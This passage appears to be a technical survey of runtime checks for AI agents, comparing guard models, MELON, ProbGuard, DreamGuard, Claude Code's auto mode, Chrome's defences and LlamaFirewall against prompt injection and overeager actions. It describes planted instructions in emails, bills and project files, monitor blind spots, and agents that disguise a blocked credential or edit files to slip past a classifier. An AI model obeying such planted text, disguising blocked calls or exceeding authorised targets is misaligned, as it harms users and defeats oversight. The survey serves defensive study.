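- Argument validation checks that the arguments have the form the tool expects and make sense in context.
- The tool coverage check looks for a required call that the agent has skipped.
- The relevance and cost check looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

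Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs all three guardrails, after reading the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call. Although they are described as rule-based, the guardrails are judge models that answer narrow questions, so they are less predictable than the payment rule. All three run at the same time. If any finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its call up to twice. If the second revision also fails, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person.

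With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and caused 2 of 429 successful tasks to fail. About four out of five of the original failures remained. Across six models, the guardrails raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt changed it by −0.3 to 5.5 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks and scored the results, which may favour guardrails that run on the same model. Human annotators agreed with its scoring in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias. Most of the failures were ordinary errors, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm the guardrails would prevent. Naik and colleagues don't report how much delay the guardrails add.

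The coverage check addresses the most common failure, leaving out a required call. But it runs only when the agent proposes some other call, so an agent that goes straight to its final answer never triggers it.

### Guard models that rate each call

A guard model is a judge model trained specifically to recognise unsafe behaviour. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained one called TS-Guard, which reads the user's request, the history, the proposed call and, where available, the tool descriptions. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions:

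1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the proposed call connected with an attack by a third party?
3. Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

Only the third answer is needed to decide whether to run the call. The other two give the model more to learn from, because a model trained only on the final verdict gets no credit for finding the right reason. Mou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each example and learns from the ones that score best. The score for an answer is

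    reward = 1 − (1/3)·e_request − (1/3)·e_attack − (1/3)·e_call

where each e is 1 if the model got that question wrong and 0 otherwise.

TS-Guard was tested on individual calls from saved agent runs, including 1,220 calls from *AgentDojo*, of which 352 were unsafe. It caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls and, judging by its accuracy, flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, on the same task, caught every unsafe call but flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Even 7% is high for a check that runs on every call. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of harmless four-call tasks would have at least one false alarm.

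TS-Guard's largest lead was on tool calls from Agent Security Bench (ASB), a collection of attacks on agents in ten fields of work. TS-Guard was 95% accurate on these calls, and no other model exceeded 66%. But it was trained partly on calls from three of the ten fields, which probably explains some of its lead.

*StepGuard*, published in August 2026 by a team that shares a member with Mou's, tries to stop the guard from relying on such cues. To create its training data, a program generates a run in which the agent does something unsafe at one step. The program then goes back to just before that step and generates two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. All three runs are identical before that step, so the guard can only tell the safe runs from the unsafe one by what the agent does from then on. The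 program also generates harmless runs with the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

The team tested each guard with the same agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B. In each cell below, the first figure measures harm and the second is the share of harmless tasks completed. The harm figure is the attack success rate for *AgentDojo* and *AgentDyn*, and a score for malicious actions for *AgentHarm*, where the users themselves make harmful requests.

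| | *AgentDojo* | *AgentDyn* | *AgentHarm* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 25.1% / 89.7% | 21.2% / 73.3% | 22.8 / 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% / 92.8% | 13.8% / 70.0% | 5.4 / 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% / 90.7% | 9.3% / 66.7% | 3.4 / 52.8% |

According to the paper's summary, StepGuard cuts attack success by 77.3% and task completion by only 2.8 points. These figures average *AgentDojo* with *AgentDyn*, which hides the weaker results on *AgentDyn*, the harder test. On *AgentDyn*, where some third-party instructions are helpful, StepGuard stopped a little over half of the attacks that would have succeeded, and task completion fell by 6.6 points. On *AgentHarm*, the agent completed about a quarter less harmless work. The small gains in task completion on *AgentDojo* could be chance, since they amount to one task out of 97 for StepGuard and three for TS-Guard.

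StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per call, or 2.5 seconds over an average *AgentDojo* task, which was 7% of the total running time. TS-Guard took about 0.9 seconds per call.

The team also read all 575 of StepGuard's errors on five sets of saved runs. In three of these sets, the task is to judge a whole run, so not all the errors concern single calls.

| 307 false alarms | Share | 268 missed risks | Share |
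|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 43.6% | Malicious intent | 19.8% |
| Suspicious text that the agent handled safely | 25.7% | Misunderstood or malicious tool | 17.5% |
| Clumsy work mistaken for a danger | 20.8% | Breach of authorisation or privacy | 17.5% |
| Other | 9.8% | Harm that builds up over several steps | 17.5% |
| | | Planted instruction that depends on context | 16.4% |
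| | | Other | 11.2% |

The false alarms come mainly from the use of sensitive tools, which is a problem for the bill-paying assistant because its job is to use one. The missed risks are more varied, so no single fix would cover them. In one case, an agent submitted academic work under another person's identity. StepGuard passed it because the run contained no planted instruction, data leak or damage to a system.

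A better test of how StepGuard handles unfamiliar material used 100 runs from an outside dataset, which the team labelled by hand. StepGuard caught 88% of the unsafe runs and flagged 24% of the safe ones. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that had not led to any unsafe action, so StepGuard would probably flag a smaller share of safe runs in ordinary traffic.

### Running the step without the user's request

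If an assistant proposes to pay a stranger because an email told it to, it would probably propose the same payment without knowing what the user had asked for. Zhu and colleagues turned this into a detector called MELON, which needs no training. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent's model proposes a call a_t from the normal history.
2. The same model also runs on a masked history. A neutral prompt that normally needs no tools replaces the user's request, the agent's own earlier actions disappear, and a single block of text holds all the tool outputs so far.
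3. The harness saves any tool calls from the masked run in a list B, which it keeps for the rest of the task.
4. An embedding model turns the calls into vectors, and the harness compares a_t with every call in B.

The alarm rule, with a threshold θ, is

    alarm  if  similarity(a_t, b) > θ  for any call b in B

The list is necessary because the two runs can propose the same call at different steps. A hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the masked run has no other task and may propose the attacker's call several steps earlier. The detector compares only tool calls because the surrounding text can differ even when both runs are about to make the same call.

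A simpler detector would raise an alarm whenever the masked run proposed any call. Zhu and colleagues rejected this because many planted instructions fail to divert the agent. Those instructions would still trigger calls in the masked run, so the harness would interrupt an agent that was doing the user's work.

Tests of MELON on *AgentDojo* covered three models and four kinds of attack. On GPT-4o, combined with a defence that adds wording to the agent's prompt, MELON reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%, with a utility of 68.72%. It runs the agent's model an extra time at every step, which roughly doubles the bill for the model. The two runs can happen at the same time, so the added wait may be short.

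The method can block actions the user wants, because it assumes that the agent shouldn't act on instructions in what it reads. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the plumber, whose bill contains a request for payment. If the masked run responds to the bill by proposing the payment, the harness will block it. Zhu and colleagues argue that the saved list can't add false alarms, because a match shows that the model is following instructions from a tool output. But in this case the user has, in effect, asked the model to follow the instructions on the bill. How often this would happen depends on the neutral prompt and the wording of the bill, so a developer would have to test it on genuine bills.

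MELON can also miss attacks. A planted instruction that makes sense only alongside the user's request may have no effect in the masked run. A forged bill is harder to catch because it looks just like a real one. If the masked run doesn't act on bills, MELON will allow the forged one, and if it does, MELON will block real bills too. MELON also can't detect most of the agent's own mistakes, since the masked run is unlikely to repeat them.

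### Estimating where a run is heading

Some calls are harmful only because of what came before or what is likely to follow. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together the steps expose a confidential file.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of unsafe outcomes from records of past runs. A developer writes true-or-false statements about the agent's situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the developer marks some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from each state to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only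 on the current one.

Here is an invented example for the bill-paying assistant, with three states:

- W: the assistant is working with an account number that the user hasn't confirmed
- F: the task has finished safely
- U: money has gone to the wrong account

Suppose the assistant was in W 200 times in past runs. At the next step it was still in W 120 times, in F 72 times and in U 8 times. The estimated probabilities are therefore 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. Let q be the probability that an assistant now in W never reaches U. Since F and U are both final,

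    q = 0.60·q + 0.36·1 + 0.04·0
    q = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90

The risk at the next step is only 4%, but the risk over the rest of the task is 10%, because the assistant may stay in W for several steps and run the same risk each time. ProbGuard intervenes when q falls below a threshold that the developer sets. It would intervene here with a threshold of 0.95 but not with 0.85.

Raw counts would give a probability of zero to any harm that never occurred in the recorded runs, so ProbGuard adds a small number to the count for every possible transition. If the eight bad runs had ended safely instead, the raw counts would give q = 1. Adding one to each count gives 81/82, or about 0.99.

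ProbGuard gives the same estimate to every run in the same state. An assistant with the plumber's real new account number and one with a thief's are both in W, so both get 0.90. The higher threshold stops both payments, and the lower one allows both. For this assistant, ProbGuard would do little more than the simpler rule about confirmed accounts. It is more useful where danger grows gradually, as with an unattended stove.

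Wang and colleagues tested it on household agents and self-driving vehicles, neither of which handles email or money. In the household tests, prompting the agent to reconsider after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks it completed without monitoring. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In the driving tests, it gave at best 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation, at a threshold with no false alarms. The delay was under 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for vehicles.

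DreamGuard uses a small neural network to condense the task, the history and the proposed call into a fixed-size list of numbers, so a developer doesn't need to define the states. From this list it predicts the situation after the call, then produces one score for the risk that the call itself does harm and another for the risk that the run is heading towards harm. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues gave the harmful step and the one just before it a target of 1, with lower targets for earlier steps.

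A single early warning sign is weak evidence, so DreamGuard keeps two averages of the second score. One covers the whole run, with more weight on recent steps, and the other covers only the last few steps. It combines them with the immediate risk:

    S = 1 − (1 − w_1·p_now) · (1 − w_2·p_run) · (1 − w_3·p_recent)

    block  if p_now is above the blocking threshold
    hold   otherwise, if S is above the holding threshold
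    pass   otherwise

If every weight w is 1 and the scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, S is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.62. Three fairly low scores can therefore be enough to hold a call. Lin and colleagues used safe runs to set both thresholds so as to limit false alarms.

In tests, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the long unsafe runs. When it guarded working agents, its safety rate was 72.92% and task utility was 90.38%, so it was much less reliable in use than the first figure suggests. Its main advantage is speed. It takes about 25 milliseconds per call because it updates its list of numbers instead of rereading the whole history. Compressing the history into those numbers may lose details that matter, such as one digit of an account number.

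### What happens after an alarm

The figures above for Naik and colleagues' guardrails, StepGuard, MELON, ProbGuard and DreamGuard all come from their developers' own tests. Two teams other than its developers have tested TS-Guard, but both were comparing it with their own guards, and one was the *StepGuard* team. Both found that it stops most attacks, but they disagree about what happens to the user's task, which depends on how the harness responds to an alarm.

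The harness can end the whole run, which is safe but abandons the user's task over one bad email. Mou and colleagues designed ToolSafe to avoid this. When TS-Guard flags a call, the harness doesn't run it, and the agent gets feedback and can try something else. They report that this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and improved completion of harmless tasks under attack by about 10%.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, found that ToolSafe often lost the user's task. They think its feedback is too general, since it mainly suggests that the agent try a safer tool call. Their own guard model, Tri-Guard, published in June 2026, gives one of three verdicts with a written explanation:

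- Proceed: the harness runs the call.
- Update: the agent receives the explanation and revises its plan, and Tri-Guard checks the new call before it can run. If the agent uses up a fixed number of attempts, the run ends.
- Refuse: the agent writes a refusal and the run ends. This is for requests that are harmful as a whole.

Sun and colleagues tested four agents on ASB. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of user tasks completed, when a tool output contained a planted instruction. They also ran TS-Guard inside their own procedure to separate the procedure's effect from the guard model's.

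| Agent | No guard | ToolSafe | New procedure with TS-Guard | New procedure with Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% / 1.6% | 10.2% / 16.0% | 4.2% / 0.6% | 6.1% / 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2% / 57.7% | 2.9% / 10.1% | 4.4% / 30.6% | 7.7% / 75.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.7% / 36.4% | 4.7% / 10.2% | 4.0% / 13.2% | 6.1% / 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% / 70.4% | not reported | 3.5% / 52.3% | 11.4% / 72.8% |

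Within the same procedure, Tri-Guard let through slightly more attacks than TS-Guard with every agent, but the agents completed far more of their users' tasks. So an agent needs to be told which part of its plan to drop, not just given a chance to revise it. The comparison is a little unfair to TS-Guard, which wasn't trained to give these three verdicts. The benefit is also smaller for a better agent. GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of its tasks without a guard and 72.8% with Tri-Guard.

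These results don't necessarily contradict *StepGuard*, which found that TS-Guard didn't reduce the agent's task completion on *AgentDojo*. *StepGuard* measured completion on harmless tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues measured it during attacks, when there is much more for a guard to flag.

An agent told that its call was blocked may try to disguise the call instead of correcting it. The OpenAI model that disguised a login credential did so after a scanner had blocked its first attempt. A detailed explanation helps an agent correct a mistake, but it may also help an agent that is trying to get past the check. *StepGuard*'s harness tells the agent to reconsider without showing it the guard's reasoning, which is safer but gives the agent less help in correcting a mistake. Whether or not the harness explains the block, it should check the revised call as strictly as the original.

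The danger in Sun and colleagues' tests came from an attacker. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) instead tested guards on agents that operate a desktop computer for users with innocent requests. They built 45 tasks that the agent could finish either safely or by taking an unsafe shortcut, such as overwriting a file it should have kept or giving too many people access. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guard, it still completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell to 15.

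The guard therefore prevented two of 17 unsafe completions, a difference small enough to be chance, and did not increase safe completions. Yet the same guard was 79.9% accurate on a separate set of 324 proposed actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The tests differ in how the unsafe actions relate to the user's task. Of the 128 unsafe actions in the labelled set, 107 came from a model that had invented a different task for the agent, so a guard could catch many of them by checking whether they were relevant to the user's request. A tempting shortcut does advance the user's task, so a relevance check would not catch it, and the guard was much less accurate on actions from runs that offered one.

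### The bill-paying assistant

The table shows how the payment rule, StepGuard, MELON and ProbGuard would handle five errors the assistant might make. The entries follow from how each method works, not from a test. The ProbGuard entries apply if its states record whether the user has confirmed the account and how much the assistant has paid into it that day.

| Error | Payment rule | StepGuard | MELON | ProbGuard |
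|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email tells the assistant to pay a stranger | Stops it | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Can stop it |
| A forged bill contains a false account number | Stops it | Misses it | Treats it like a genuine bill | Treats it like any new payee |
| The assistant pays the electrician by mistake | Misses it | Probably stops it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| The assistant pays 210 for a bill of 120 | Misses it | May stop it | Misses it | Misses it |
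| The assistant makes three payments of 400 to one account | Stops the second | May miss it | Usually misses it | Can stop it |

The payment rule stops the forged bill only because it stops every payment to a new account, including genuine ones. It misses the payment to the electrician because his account is on the list, and the payment of 210 because it is under the limit. StepGuard can read the request and the bill, so it might catch both errors. It has no evidence that the forged bill is forged, because the payment matches everything it can read.

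MELON adds little protection for payments, because the rule already stops money from going to strangers. It would be more useful for the assistant's email tool, where a list of approved recipients would be too restrictive and the user rarely wants the assistant to send an email just because another email asked it to.

None of the four would catch an assistant that forgets to pay the bill and tells the user it has finished, because it never proposes a payment for them to check.

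## How do deployed products combine the two checks?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the agent in Google's Chrome browser both screen what the agent reads and then check the actions it proposes. Each product's second check receives little or none of the text that strangers wrote, so an attack that fools the agent can't easily fool that check too. Anthropic has published error rates for its system and Google hasn't, so most of the public evidence is about Claude Code.

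### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many had probably stopped reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which classifiers take over the approvals. As Anthropic describes it, the process has five steps:

1. A probe scans each tool output before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attack, the harness adds a warning and passes the output on.
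2. The agent proposes a call. Reading and searching files need no further check. Nor do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, such as a shell command or a web request, goes to a separate language model. It gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the verdict is to block, the same model considers the call again, this time reasoning in writing. The harness blocks the call only if the model still objects.
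5. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and asks the user.

The probe never blocks anything itself, and Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for it. The figures below are for the classifier in steps 3 and 4:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
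|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both verdicts | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second verdict can cancel an alarm but can't raise a new one. It cancelled about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because blocking one harmless call in twelve would have made the product tiresome to use.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, and leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

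In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but none of the changes it tried did more good than harm.

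### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target isn't. Its 128 prompts involve deleting code branches or stored files, cancelling jobs and restarting services. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also contains similarly named jobs the user hasn't mentioned.

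The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that auto mode never sent to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The test exaggerates this problem somewhat, because it used simulated tools and text files in place of a real system, but some real projects keep live settings in such files.

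Among the actions it checked, the classifier also missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). These cases were hard because the right and wrong targets had similar names, and the classifier wasn't shown the tool output that distinguished them. For example, a command to cancel one job looks routine even if the job belongs to someone else. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier judges how sweeping a command is, not whether the user authorised its particular target.

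They stress that 81% and 17% aren't directly comparable, because their prompts deliberately probe the limits of what the user authorised. That seems right, and neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use. Together, the figures suggest that auto mode is much better at detecting drastic commands than routine commands aimed at the wrong target.

With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of prompts safely, up from 29.7%. That is four more prompts out of 128, with one run each, so the difference could be due to chance. A language model judged whether each action was authorised, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. The results are for the version of auto mode available in April 2026.

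### People compared with the classifier

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions could still be an improvement on a person who approves nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

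| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's stayed the same. Willison points out that auto mode would still have allowed the other 11%.

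The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain entirely. Real users also approve 97% of requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

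The study is good evidence that the classifier beats someone clicking through dozens of requests, but it provides little evidence about how the classifier compares with a careful reviewer. In its March post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

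The decline over a session is a good reason to ask people for approval rarely. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been rejected over preference, not safety, but the difference suggests that people do read a request when it seems worth reading.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

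### What has changed since March

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode started as an optional research preview for Team customers. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan in recent versions. The default classifier model is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the March error rates are for an older model.

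The classifier is now meant to refuse data theft even when the user asks for it. The harness also checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. But most edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier, so much of the gap Ji and colleagues found remains.

Two outside companies have tested auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen, though the classifier began to miss about 2% of the attacks it used to catch.

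The other company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 planted instructions ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. But even with auto mode switched off, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with no approval check and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. A check on actions can therefore stop most attacks that the agent would otherwise carry out. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the current success rate may be different.

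### Chrome

A browser agent can reach every site where the user is logged in, which may include their email and bank. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's defences, which rely less on detection than Claude Code's do.

A classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions. It runs alongside the planning model and can block an action that is based on a page it has flagged. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page. If it rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

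Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A separate component, which doesn't read web content either, decides which sites are relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent may read some of these sites but not act on them, and may also click or type on others. Information from the permitted sites can go only to the sites where the agent may type. The first version had only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

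When the agent's model composes a web address, a separate check in ordinary code allows it only if it is a known public address. This prevents the leak described at the start, in which an agent puts an account number into the address of a page it requests.

Finally, the agent asks the user before it opens a sensitive site, such as a bank, or signs in with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, it is designed to ask permission first or let the user complete the step.

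If Chrome's agent were paying the plumber, a planted instruction to send data to an unknown site would have to get past the page classifier, the critic and the site limits. These checks would be much less likely to stop a forged bill, because the bank is the right site and paying the plumber is the user's goal. The last defence would be asking the user to confirm the payment.

Google tests the system with its own automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. Parker gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can assess the design but not how well it works.

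### LlamaFirewall and Spider-Sense

LlamaFirewall is a set of open-source checks that Meta uses in its own products. It includes Prompt Guard 2, the small classifier described earlier, which reads user messages and tool outputs. It also includes AlignmentCheck, a judge model that compares the agent's actions and written reasoning with what the user asked for. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two separately and together on saved *AgentDojo* runs:

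| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks than Prompt Guard 2, but its false alarms kept the agents from completing about a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. It is also much slower, and Meta calls it experimental. Once AlignmentCheck is running, adding Prompt Guard 2 has little downside.

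These figures measure detection more than prevention, because an attack counted as prevented if either check flagged the run at any point, even after the harmful call.

Spider-Sense, a research system rather than a product, saves time by settling most checks with a quick comparison. When the agent decides that something looks risky, Spider-Sense uses embeddings to compare it with a store of known attacks. If the item is similar enough to one of them, the check ends there. Otherwise, a language model reasons about it using the closest examples. The agent then uses the result to decide whether to accept the item, reject it or remove the dangerous part.

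Auto mode's quick first check clears most calls, and only calls that raise an alarm get a second check, so a new kind of attack that seems harmless at first gets through. In Spider-Sense, the quick check can only match known attacks, and unfamiliar items get the slower examination. This would work better against new attacks if the agent reliably flagged them. But an attacker may be steering the agent, which also decides what to do with the result. Auto mode leaves neither the flagging nor the final decision to the agent.

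Yu and colleagues report that Spider-Sense had the lowest attack success and false-positive rates of the systems they compared on their own benchmark, which includes 153 harmless items made to resemble attacks. Nobody seems to have tested it on an agent after an attacker has weakened its ability to detect risk.

### What should a checker read?

A checker that reads untrusted text can be fooled by the same trick as the agent, but without that text it may lack the facts it needs to judge the tool call.

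Anthropic removes tool outputs from the auto mode classifier's input because attacks enter through them. It also removes the agent's own messages, because a hijacked or overeager agent might write a persuasive excuse. The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic argues that the missing text rarely matters. For example, sending the user's passwords to a web address is wrong even if a file contains instructions to do so.

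Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs to the classifier's input made it worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages along with those two reduced its misses further, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. These comparisons seem to rest on the small set of overeager actions, so they don't establish which inputs work best for other kinds of harm.

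The tests by Ji and colleagues show most clearly why leaving out tool outputs is a problem. To determine whether a job belongs to the user, the classifier needs a fact that appears only in a tool output. Anthropic concedes that when the user hasn't named a job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, by contrast, reads the agent's full reasoning. That reasoning can reveal a change of goal before the agent makes a harmful call, but it can also pass the attacker's argument on to the checker. The attacks in *AgentDojo* were aimed at agents, not at checkers, so AlignmentCheck's good results there don't show that reading the reasoning is safe.

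The most promising approach is to give the checker facts collected by ordinary code. Anthropic has moved in this direction by telling the classifier whether a project has unsaved work and whether a code repository is public. An attacker has very little room to insert text into facts like these. Adding this kind of context was also the main change behind the improvement in Apollo's test.

The same approach would suit the bill-paying assistant. Its harness could give the checker the amount, the account number and their sources, and leave out the rest of the email. An attacker could still supply a false amount or account number, but any claim in the email that the payment is urgent or that the user has already approved it wouldn't reach the checker.

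*Shall We Approve?* (2026) bases approval on a command's consequences, using a harness that can roll back the command if the approver blocks it. This would help with changes to files, where a command's wording may not show everything it does, but not with payments or emails, which the harness can't undo.

A checker that reads no tool outputs still has to trust the user's message. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction to make a call in that message, auto mode allowed every call. This is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but dangerous if the text came from somewhere else, such as the prefilled links that some websites use to plant requests in an assistant.

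The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that can be stored with a project. Anthropic makes auto mode ignore classifier settings stored in a project, because whoever wrote a downloaded project could use them to grant it permissions. But a downloaded project can also include a CLAUDE.md, so that file seems to be one way for a stranger's text to reach the classifier.

### How misses combine

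Suppose an observation detector misses 20% of attacks and a decision detector misses 17%. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both, and the chance of that is

    P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the two detectors' errors are independent, their combined miss rate is 0.20 × 0.17, or 3.4%. If the first detector misses every attack that the second misses, the combined rate is 17%, and the first detector adds nothing. If they never miss the same attack, the combined rate is zero. A developer can't tell which of these is true from the separate miss rates.

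Two of the tests above measured both checks on the same items, so it is possible to compare their combined miss rate with the one expected from independent errors:

| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 42.7% and 16.4% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| Paid tester and auto mode | 86.4% and 11.0% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 11.0% |

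The figures for Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck are shares of the attacks that succeeded with no check in place. In both pairs, the checks tended to miss the same things. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so also asking them would have added very little protection.

Anthropic argues that getting past both its layers is much harder than getting past either one, because the classifier never sees the text that fooled the agent. This is a good reason to expect the two layers to fail together less often on planted instructions, but the March post doesn't measure how often they do. The probe only adds a warning, so how much it helps also depends on whether the agent heeds that warning.

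For other threats, multiplying the two rates makes no sense. Auto mode's 17% is its miss rate for overeager actions, which usually involve no planted text. A probe for planted text would miss practically all of them, so the combined miss rate would stay at about 17%. A forged bill contains nothing suspicious for either check to find, so the combined miss rate could be close to 100%.

Combining the checks can increase false alarms. If either check can stop a task, the pair will stop at least as large a share of harmless tasks as the worse check does alone, and that share can be as high as the sum of the two rates. Developers should therefore test the two checks together, on the same attacks and the same harmless tasks, and measure the results separately for each kind of threat.

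## When is detection not enough?

A detector stops only the attacks it recognises, and researchers disagree about whether its misses can ever become rare enough to ignore. A spending limit or a blocked network connection works even when the attack goes undetected, but it also prevents some useful work.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

Some expect prompt injection to last as long as language models read instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. OWASP, the community behind the Top 10 list of agent risks, takes this position in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (2026). OWASP calls the root cause architectural and connects prompt injection with six of the ten risks on its list, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). If OWASP is right, a detector can make attacks harder but can't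 remove the weakness.

Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the tags that mark who wrote each part of a model's prompt. They found that models rely more on a text's style than on its tag. Attack texts that resembled a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average, but 10% of the time after the researchers reworded them in a different style. In Willison's example, a user seeks a forbidden answer, but a model that misjudges who wrote a text is also vulnerable to a planted email.

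The other camp points to falling attack success rates. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, an attacker who adapted to the model still succeeded in 1.4% of attempts on its browser extension with safeguards on, and Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports much better results. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

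| Test | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 81 | 11 | 0 |
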